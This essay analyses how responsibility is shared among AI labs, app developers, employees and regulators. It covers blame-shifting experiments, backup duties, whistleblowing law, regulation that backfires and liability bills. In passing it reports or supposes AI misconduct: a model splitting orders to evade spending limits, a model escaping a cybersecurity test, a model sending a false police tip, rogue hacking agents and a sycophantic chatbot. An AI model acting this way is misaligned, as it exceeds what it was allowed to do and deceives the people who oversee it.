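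Deciders who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, the deciders lost only 1.31 points, while the deputy lost 3.96. The deciders apparently expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, and other students who played ten rounds delegated more often in the later ones.

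Recipients spared the decider even when he could get the unfair split only by delegating. He lost 1.53 points in that case, although he could have guaranteed a fair result by choosing it. Companies know about this effect. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consultancy that advertised temporary executives who would make a troubled firm's unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted" by the resentment.

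In another version, the decider could leave the choice to a die roll, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. If the roll produced that split, he lost 2.98 points in punishment, compared with 4.64 if he had chosen it himself. Using the die reduced his punishment by about a third, whereas passing the decision to a person reduced it by more than two-thirds. If the public judges companies as these students judged each other, a research company may escape more blame by having an employee approve the agent's orders than by letting the agent order alone, even if she catches no errors. Companies would then have a reason to create operator jobs in which people take the blame for other people's design decisions.

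However, shifting the blame didn't make the results worse in the single-round games. When recipients could punish, they got the unfair split about 38% of the time without delegation and 39% with it, because most deputies chose fairly. The danger for AI is greater if the firm can choose its deputy, since it may choose one who will do what it wants.

### When one refusal isn't enough

A person may also take less care because she thinks her choice won't change the outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy mice. They showed the participants a video of how the mice would die. About half decided alone about one mouse. The others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen, and if anyone in the group took the money, eight mice died.

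Among participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if deciding in a group had no effect. All the mice assigned to groups died. The mice in the experiment were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved many of them, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

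Most of the deaths in the groups occurred because preventing them required all eight people to refuse, not because people's consciences were weaker in groups. Even if people in groups had been as reluctant as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse was 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. In the intercom experiment, by contrast, one student was enough to get help. An AI supply chain contains both kinds of situation. One firm can block an order even if the others were careless, so adding firms with the power to block makes the chain safer. But if ten laboratories can each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, all ten have to hold back, and adding laboratories makes the chain less safe even if nobody becomes less conscientious.

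People who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. Falk and colleagues asked participants about this belief only after they had chosen, so some may have adjusted their answers to excuse themselves. A second experiment, in which people could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer, produced the same difference between groups and individuals. When group members chose one after another, almost everyone who knew that someone before them had taken the money took it too. A laboratory that publicly abandons a safeguard may similarly lead its competitors to do the same.

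The replaceable weapons scientist reasons in the same way. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". The researchers estimate that about 14% of the participants would have refused the money whatever they expected the others to do. That minority is too small to sustain a safety rule that depends on everyone's restraint.

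### Asking someone to watch

A simple agreement to watch someone's belongings can make a bystander much more likely to stop a theft. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Moriarty describes thefts staged at Jones Beach in New York in 1972, in which an accomplice took a portable radio from an unattended blanket. People who had agreed to watch the owner's things stopped the thief far more often than people who hadn't. The same happened in cafeterias when someone took a suitcase. In a preliminary test reported in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found that no bystanders intervened without such an agreement.

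Everyone on the beach had the same general duty to help a neighbour when they could easily do so, but a brief request made it one person's task. The people who had agreed were also more likely to notice the theft. Similarly, an engineer who has accepted the job of looking for unusual orders will probably see some that a colleague with the same screen would miss.

Dividing work weakens responsibility when a group shares a task that nobody in particular owns, as in the intercom experiment, but much less when a particular person has agreed to do a particular thing. Most of Widder and Nafus's participants shared ethical questions that nobody owned, because their companies had divided the engineering carefully but left those questions to whoever came next. In an AI firm, having one person agree to read the fault reports every Monday may work better than telling everyone they are responsible for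 safety.

The person also needs somebody to answer to. Cooper and colleagues use political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which someone must explain herself to others who can question her, judge her answer and perhaps penalize her. The sunbather expected the owner to come back and ask about the radio. If nobody asks Maria what she found, her Monday task may become a formality.

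Naming an owner for each task has a drawback, which Widder and Nafus recognise. A developer with a clear list of tasks doesn't have to think about anything else, and some dangers won't be on anyone's list. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent police a false tip had such a gap. More detailed lists can reduce these gaps but can't eliminate them.

Thompson also wants someone to be responsible for the gaps. He proposes appointing people to monitor how an organisation divides its work and to change that division, or recommend changes, where necessary. If they neglect this duty, others will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure. He admits the irony that his solution to many hands is "more hands—but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

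Thompson illustrates the need for overseers with the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals and spoke of a "failure of imagination". It reported that agencies hadn't shared information, without saying who should have shared it. Thompson objects that nobody could tell from these findings which jobs to redesign. His evidence consists of cases, so it can't show how often overseers prevent disasters. Overseers will need enough independence to tell a senior manager that her department has left something undone.

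### From people to firms

None of these experiments studied firms. The intercom experiment is the least applicable of them to dealings between firms, because a student had seconds to decide and couldn't speak to the others, while an app developer has months and can phone the laboratory. Situations inside a firm can closely resemble the experiment, though. If an automated monitor posts a warning to a channel with 40 engineers, each may assume that another is already investigating.

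The mouse experiment probably applies better, because a firm can deliberately make the same calculation. Suppose five competitors will sell an agent that places unrestricted orders. A sixth firm that refuses loses customers, and its managers may decide that refusing protects nobody. They may also cut safety work to save money, even if they feel fully responsible for it. Assigning the work to someone won't remove that motive.

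Whether firms can shift blame depends on who is judging. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, much as the students punished the deputy. The Canadian tribunal didn't let Air Canada pass responsibility to its chatbot, and international nuclear safety principles establish in advance that an operator can't delegate its prime responsibility. Firms that expect to be held responsible anyway have less to gain from finding a deputy.

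A contract between two firms may not work in the same way as the agreement on the beach. "The laboratory will investigate reported faults" assigns the duty to an organisation with hundreds of employees, any of whom can assume that a colleague is responsible. The contract becomes more like the agreement on the beach only when the laboratory gives the job to someone who knows it is hers and has time to do it. The sunbathers also had to keep their promise for only a few minutes. If the engineer who reads the fault reports leaves and nobody takes over her inbox, the reports will go unread even though the laboratory still has a contractual duty to investigate them.

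## Must one party act when another fails to do its part?

Suppose the laboratory has stopped reading its fault reports, and the app developer notices that its report of a serious fault has gone unanswered for a month. The app developer might say that it sent the report and the rest is the laboratory's job. Or it might have a backup duty, which is a duty to act when the responsible party has failed to. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has already done her fair share can have such a duty. They mostly discuss drowning children, poverty and refugees, but firms also excuse themselves by saying they have done their part.

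### The fair-share cap

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that helping people in need is a task that everyone able to help holds in common. Each person must do what would be her fair share if everyone took part. If others do nothing, she may have to help in a different way, but she doesn't have to sacrifice more than she would have if they had complied. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he writes, in a passage that Noggle (2009) quotes in *Give Till It Hurts?*

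Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers agents who could avert a harm by acting together and who each know their fair share, though some of them shirk. He argues that justice does not require the others to do more than their share, because the shirkers could have chosen otherwise and so are responsible for the injustice that remains. He allows that the others may have a humanitarian obligation to do more. Collins (2017), in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, discusses Miller's example of a thief, Bert, who takes Anne's money and runs away. It would be bizarre to say that Charles, who had nothing to do with the theft, must repay her.

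### Who else is at the pond?

These views are usually tested with a case from Peter Singer, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss in *Partial Compliance Theory*. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. Nine adults walk away. On a strict fair-share view, the tenth may save one child and leave. If a fallen tree had kept the other nine from the water, most people would say that she had to save all ten children, and the children need her just as much when the nine have left by choice. Noggle cites a larger version by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which 100 people are drowning and 100 bystanders have a life preserver each. If only one bystander is willing to help, the fair-share view allows her to throw a single life preserver and let the other 99 people drown.

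Philosophers disagree about whether Murphy accepts this result. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, reads him as applying the cap even to drowning children. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say he may exempt some special emergencies, but not repeated ones. The exemption would make his view more plausible, but he would have to concede that saving lives can outweigh fairness.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska's best objection is about an adult who does more than her share. If one adult easily saves all ten children, the other nine adults have no duty left, because there is nobody to save. So what a person must do already depends on what others have done, and it is hard to see why others' actions could reduce her duty but never increase it.

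The philosopher Anja Karnein argues, as Collins reports, that this unfairness doesn't release the tenth adult from her duty, because what the adults owe one another is separate from what each of them owes the children. The nine who left treated her unfairly, but the children didn't, so their claim on her is as strong as before. Finley adds that the nine commit two wrongs, one against the children they abandoned and one against the person who had to do their work. The tenth adult has to save the children and may then ask the other nine for compensation.

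Finley also describes a real case. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy's navy began a search and rescue operation that saved well over 100,000 people in a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost, but the EU operation that replaced it concentrated on border control, and thousands more people have since died or gone missing. Italy had a legitimate complaint against its neighbours. But if its ships had stopped after rescuing Italy's share while other boats were sinking within reach, migrants would have drowned because of a dispute between governments.

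When the stakes are high, a party can therefore be required to do more than its fair share, but there is still a limit to what it must sacrifice. Collins discusses the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand jet in Antarctica, which killed 257 people and which an inquiry blamed mainly on the airline's procedures. She argues that the airline's present staff might have to forgo a pay rise to help compensate the families, but wouldn't have to become destitute. *The limits of nonideal duties* (Chahboun 2024) partly defends Murphy by pointing out that his critics often fail to say where the duty to do other people's work ends. That is a fair criticism, and "a reasonable cost" is only a rough answer, but it does let the limit rise with the stakes. A firm might have to give up a month's revenue to prevent a pandemic, but not to correct an order for gloves.

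### When firms fail each other

Collins also argues that it makes sense to talk of someone's share of a duty only inside an organised group, such as an airline, that can make decisions and assign roles. This weakens the fair-share defence for AI firms, because an AI supply chain mostly isn't such a group, although a single laboratory is. Contracts and laws assign only some of the tasks in the chain, so a firm that says it has done its share may be referring to a share it chose for itself.

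Murphy's cap also applies only to duties to help, and firms in a supply chain are rarely bystanders. Suppose the research company requires its biosafety officer to sign for every living organism, and someone sets the ordering agent to fill in the signature automatically. The laboratory runs the model on its own computers and notices this in the requests. If it carries on, its model will place orders that nobody is checking. The laboratory's duty not to contribute to serious harm applies however much safety work it has already done.

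An upstream party can also fail to do its part. Suppose a former employee of the laboratory sends the research company an internal report showing that the model split orders to avoid spending limits in 3% of simulated runs. The laboratory left this result out of the documents it gave customers. The research company can't repeat the tests and doesn't have to try, but it can stop relying on the laboratory's assurances and have a person approve each order. It should also tell someone who can reach the other customers, since they don't know they need to take the same precautions.

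Either suspicion could be wrong, because the officer may be signing on paper and the laboratory may have fixed the fault before release. The possible responses differ greatly in how much harm they would do if the suspicion were wrong.

| Response | Laboratory's version | Research company's version | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ask the company to restore the signature | Ask the laboratory about the missing result | A few hours of work and some embarrassment |
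| Refusing part of the service | Block orders for living organisms | Stop using the agent for such orders | Delayed experiments |
| Withdrawing access | Close the company's account | Cancel the contract and remove the agent | Weeks of disruption, and possibly harm to patients if the research is medical |
| Telling a regulator | Report the company | Report the laboratory | An investigation of an innocent firm, which may share less information in future |

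A firm should usually start with the response that is easiest to reverse, provided it would work in time. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody is checking the orders. Blocking orders for organisms for two days would cost the research company $20,000. The block is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $180,000 of harm on average when the suspicion is right, because at that amount the expected benefit (0.1 × $180,000) equals the expected cost of blocking orders needlessly (0.9 × $20,000). Blocking an order for a dangerous virus easily meets that test.

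But warning the other party is low-risk only if that party is honest. A company that switched off its checks to buy a toxin would use the warning to hide the evidence, so the laboratory should block the order and go to the authorities before warning the company. Withdrawing access can also be abused, because some laboratories compete with their own customers and could use a safety concern as an excuse to shut down a rival's product. A laboratory that withdraws access should therefore give its reasons in writing and let the customer appeal to someone outside the sales team. A suspicion that one firm can't confirm alone is worth reporting to a regulator, which can question both firms and see records that neither would show the other.

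### The employee as backup

The research company learned of the missing result only because someone at the laboratory told it. When managers hide a danger, the backup duty falls to individual employees, who have much more to lose than a firm does. The philosopher Richard De George set out the standard conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, in work on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind:

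1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the firm, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

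On De George's view, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and all five together make it a duty.

These conditions protect firms from careless accusations and employees from having to ruin themselves for nothing. But applied strictly, they would almost never require anyone to warn of an AI catastrophe. Proof that would convince an outsider may not exist until after the first disaster, and an employee can rarely know whether anyone will listen. Trying every internal channel also takes time, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had only one evening to object. If a million lives could depend on a warning, a one in ten chance of being heard is a good reason to give it. The larger and nearer the danger, the less proof an employee should need and the fewer internal steps she should have to take.

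She also has to consider whom to tell. If she gives a newspaper a test report that explains how the model helped to design a virus, she may spread the danger she wants to prevent. A confidential report to a regulator carries less of that risk and does less damage if she is wrong.

Michael Davis objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that De George's theory treats the whistleblower as a passer-by who attempts a rescue. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who testified about the Challenger launch. Boisjoly suffered a great deal for testifying, and he can't have done it to prevent the astronauts' deaths, because they were already dead. Davis thinks the typical whistleblower acts because her own work is part of the wrong. On his account, she must speak if she learned of serious wrongdoing through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily and justifiably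 believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals it. She doesn't have to show that speaking will prevent any harm.

If Davis is right, much whistleblowing isn't really a backup duty. A capability researcher who reveals that her laboratory hid a fault in her own model is refusing to take part in a deception, which nobody else can do for her. She isn't doing more than her share of the safety work. Davis's view fits the people who build frontier models very well, but is less suited to an accountant at the same laboratory who accidentally finds the hidden result. The accountant's work contributes almost nothing to the danger, but she may be the only person willing to report it. De George's theory explains her duty better, so it seems best to accept both grounds for whistleblowing.

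### The right to warn

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

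The signatories asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. The last commitment resembles De George's third condition. Employees would keep trade secrets, and they would use the internal process first only if an adequate one existed.

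California's SB 53 now gives some of these employees legal protection. A frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the danger must be able to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed eligibility. A capability researcher who notices a fault outside her assigned work may not qualify. The engineer at the fine-tuning firm probably wouldn't, since her employer didn't train a frontier model, and neither would anyone at the research company. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive has covered reports of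 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Federal law in the United States has larger gaps. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government body. Private-sector protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts.

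The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would also protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. That standard has applied to federal government employees for decades. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The tracker showed no progress on the bill as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a separate proposal to override state AI laws for three years. If it overrode SB 53's protections, some employees could lose cover unless Congress replaced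 it.

Even under a good law, employees still face the problem of proving that they were punished for objecting. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may decide that objecting is too risky.

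### When everyone relies on the backup

Backup duties can also weaken the duties they are supposed to support. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people will be more tempted to neglect their duties if they know that others must make up for it. Finley answers that people who fail to do their part are still to blame even if someone else does the work, but he concedes that this doesn't settle whether they would be more tempted to fail.

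Suppose the laboratory's tests catch 95% of dangerous faults, and the app developer's tests catch 80% of those the laboratory misses. Together they catch 99%. If each firm then cuts its testing because it trusts the other, and the rates fall to 80% and 50%, together they catch only 90%, which leaves the public less safe than the laboratory's original tests would have with no backup.

In *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, Chahboun compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Similarly, a laboratory could close its biology testing team and announce the closure, so that conscientious customers have to pay for the tests. If several firms do this at once, the remaining firms may be unable to make up for the missing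 tests.

Adding backups can make it more likely that nobody acts. Suppose a test costs a firm $1 million, a disaster would cost it $10 million, and any one firm's test would prevent the disaster. If identical firms can't coordinate, game theory predicts that each will skip the test just often enough to make testing and skipping equally expensive on average. With two firms, each skips the test 10% of the time, so there is a 1% chance that nobody runs it. With ten firms, each skips it about 77% of the time, and the chance that nobody runs it rises to nearly 8%. Real firms don't choose at random, but they often have to guess what the others have done.

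Firms can reduce the temptation to neglect their duties by making neglect expensive. The app developer's contract could let it charge the laboratory for any test the laboratory promised but didn't run, and require both firms to report the failure to a regulator. Each firm should also finish and record its own tests before it sees the other's results, so that it can't use the other's good results as a reason to stop early.

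## Does it matter which party the law holds responsible?

The app developer can write penalties for neglect into its contract with the laboratory, but someone who catches the virus has no contract with either firm. The law can protect her by setting standards that the firms must meet, or by letting her sue them afterwards. Either way, legislators and courts have to decide which firms to hold responsible. Their choice can affect safety even though the firms could divide the work among themselves. In an economic model, a rule that holds the wrong firm responsible can leave a product less safe than no rule at all.

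### A safety rule that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms that build a product together. A general-purpose developer, such as the laboratory, first brings the product to some level of safety. A specialist, such as the app developer, then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms split the revenue in a proportion agreed beforehand. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount, so doubling the amount quadruples the cost.

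In the simplest example, all the constants equal 1 and the firms share the revenue equally. If the developer brings safety to *a* and the specialist raises it to *b*, the developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*² and the specialist's is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². Without rules, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. The developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

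Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from wherever it starts, so the developer invests nothing. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, which costs 0.2401 and leaves it a profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

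A weaker rule can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by investing as it would without the rule. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer.

| Minimum safety the law requires | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
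| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With both requirements, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without rules. They could not have achieved this by agreement alone. If the developer kept a promise to reach a safety level of 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its own promise to reach 1, but 0.3125 by breaking it and adding only 0.25 to the safety level. The developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't invest that much. The law helps both firms by making their promises believable. Requiring a level of 1 from the specialist alone would make the product just as safe, but the specialist would earn nothing, and one unexpected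 bill would drive it out of business.

Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for games of this kind. Whenever the firms share the revenue, there is a minimum standard for the specialist alone that makes the product less safe, and this standard is lower than the safety the firms would have reached without rules. There is also always a pair of standards, slightly above what each firm would have done anyway, that makes the product safer and both firms richer. Simulations of 49,686 games in which the firms also invested in performance showed both effects. In another example, with one developer and three specialists in different fields, a standard for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the fields and in total.

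The firms may also renegotiate how they share the revenue once they know the rule. In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, they choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. The developer gains from the weak rule whichever way the firms share the revenue. A laboratory that campaigns for light duties on its customers may therefore be protecting its profits, even if it believes that customers are the right people to regulate.

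### How far the result applies to AI

The developer in the example can stop investing because the specialist can do all of its work, but an app developer can't do all of a laboratory's work. It can add filters and limit what an agent may buy, but it can't remove expert knowledge of viruses from the model. A laboratory that neglected safety completely might have no customers able to meet even a weak standard, so it would have to keep doing some of the work.

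In the model, customers also pay more for safety. Many will pay for an agent that doesn't order the wrong gloves, but few will pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. If firms would spend little on preventing pandemics without a rule, a weak rule can't reduce that spending much. The risk that a rule backfires is therefore greatest for ordinary reliability. A rule could still increase catastrophic risk, because laboratories spend money on biological safeguards, partly to protect their reputations, and might spend less if the law made their customers responsible for screening.

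Laufer and colleagues also assume that regulators can measure safety and that firms always comply. A real regulator would struggle to tell whether its standard was slightly above or slightly below what firms would have done anyway. In the example, it could avoid the trap without knowing this exactly if it also required the developer to reach 0.25. The developer was already doing at least that much, but the requirement would stop it from cutting back. This is a good reason to give developers their own duties whenever the law regulates the firms downstream.

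### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The economic model covers minimum standards, but courts mostly deal with harm through liability, which makes a firm pay for damage after it happens. The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the choice of who must pay wouldn't affect how much harm occurred. A research company liable for dangerous orders could pay the app developer to prevent them if the developer could do so more cheaply. But bargaining in an AI supply chain is difficult. A small company usually has to accept a laboratory's standard terms and may not know about the model's faults, and the people a virus would infect can't take part.

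The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that when bargaining is difficult, the law should place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose each product built on the laboratory's model causes an average of $100,000 of harm a year through bad orders. The app developer could prevent the harm with a payment block for $10,000 a year, while the research company would need a trained reviewer at $60,000. If the app developer is liable, it will install the block.

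The cheapest avoider can change when one party's precautions protect many products. If 500 products have the same problem, adding a payment block to each would cost $5 million a year. If the laboratory could prevent the same orders for $1 million by improving the model, it would be the cheapest avoider, even though its precaution costs 100 times as much as a single block. The app developer would still be the cheapest avoider of dangers that only its own product creates, such as letting the agent pay without a spending limit, so one party need not be liable for everything that goes wrong.

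A court may also find it hard to tell who the cheapest avoider was, because the laboratory knows best what its own precautions would have cost. This is one argument for strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless, so it has little reason to try precautions that a judge wouldn't think to ask for. A strictly liable laboratory gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, including safety research that no outsider has thought of. However, strict liability may discourage useful products, because a firm has to pay for their harms but often can't charge for all their benefits. It also works as intended only if the laboratory expects to be able to pay damages.

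### Holding several firms liable

Sometimes a victim can't prove which of several careless parties caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a companion at the same time, and he couldn't tell whose pellet hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show that he hadn't caused the injury. If a court treated AI firms the same way, each would have a reason to keep good records, because they might be its only way to show that it hadn't caused the harm.

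When several parties are liable for the same harm, many legal systems apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect all of her compensation from any one of them. That party can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a dangerous order causes $20 million of harm, and a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the laboratory, 30% to the fine-tuner and 50% to the app developer, which is bankrupt. If each firm owed only its own share, the victims would lose $10 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $20 million from the laboratory. The laboratory could recover $6 million from the fine-tuner, but would bear the app developer's $10 million on top of its own $4 million share.

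Joint liability is harsh on the laboratory when the app developer cannot pay, but the victims did nothing to cause the loss and had no say in choosing the developer. The laboratory could have checked its customer's finances or required insurance. Joint liability therefore gives firms a financial reason to notice each other's failures and step in. It can also lead them to exclude small customers, since a laboratory takes on more risk by supplying a startup with no assets than by supplying a large bank.

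Sharing the cost can also weaken each firm's incentive to take precautions. Suppose three firms expect to pay a third each, whatever precautions they take. A precaution that would prevent $9 million of expected harm saves each firm only $3 million, so none would pay $4 million for it alone. A court can reduce this problem by excusing careful firms from paying, or by giving the largest share to whichever firm could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Victims can still collect from any of the firms if the court uses those shares only to divide the cost among the firms.

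### Damage that nobody can pay for

Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose a laboratory worth $50 billion could spend $5 million on a test that would reduce the chance of a million deaths by one in 100,000. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the disaster would cost at least $10 trillion and the test would be worth at least $100 million to the public. But the laboratory can lose only $50 billion, so the test would reduce its expected loss by $500,000, a tenth of the test's cost. For a fine-tuner worth $2 million, the same reduction in risk would lower its expected loss by $20.

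Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Making the firm strictly liable doesn't solve it, and joint liability only adds the assets of a few more firms. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company liable without limit for the Fukushima nuclear accident, but compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the government had to advance most of the money. In the United States, nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than 0.2% of $10 trillion.

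Compulsory insurance can improve safety, because an insurer that inspects its customers may find dangers they have missed. But no insurer could cover the largest disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making firms pay before a disaster happens, in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Artificial Intelligence Risk" (2024). If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. For example, a laboratory whose agent broke into a hospital's computers and did minor damage might have to pay for the deaths the agent could have caused.

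Weil's proposal would give the laboratory a reason to act while it still has money to lose. But judges would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened, and the most dangerous failures might not cause any smaller harm first. The proposal would make liability more useful, but it couldn't replace rules that apply before a model's release.

### The American debate

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if its makers were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

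Existing law may not do what Bessent wants. Eastland reports that courts have set few precedents on who pays for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

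Several members of Congress want to fill this gap. The Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make AI firms pay for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly, then chaired a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the other Republicans on the panel mostly emphasised competition with China. One witness, the law professor Paul Ohm, thought that state liability law and the federal ban on deceptive business practices could already apply to AI companies. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

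Hawley wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), the bill would amend the hacking law to set different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

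It makes sense to expect the developer to know more, because it can test an agent's hacking skills before anyone else uses it. The threat of prison also partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can lose her freedom even if her company has no money. But the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help people infected by a dangerous virus that the ordering agent bought through an ordinary supplier's website.

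In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft called the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue, which matters because the victims of a virus may never have used the product. An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Victims could then use the liability law that covers faulty cars and toasters, and courts wouldn't have to decide whether software counts as a product. As of early December, none of these proposals had become law.

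### The states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts, without waiting for Congress to act. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others.

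The states are suing under their consumer protection laws. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it would work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

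Consumer protection law lets a state avoid some of the difficulty of tracing harm through a supply chain. The state can compare what a company told the public with what the company knew, without proving that a particular firm caused each injury. But companies may respond by promising less. If laboratories stopped describing their safety work in public, they would be harder to accuse of deception, and everyone else would know less about their models.

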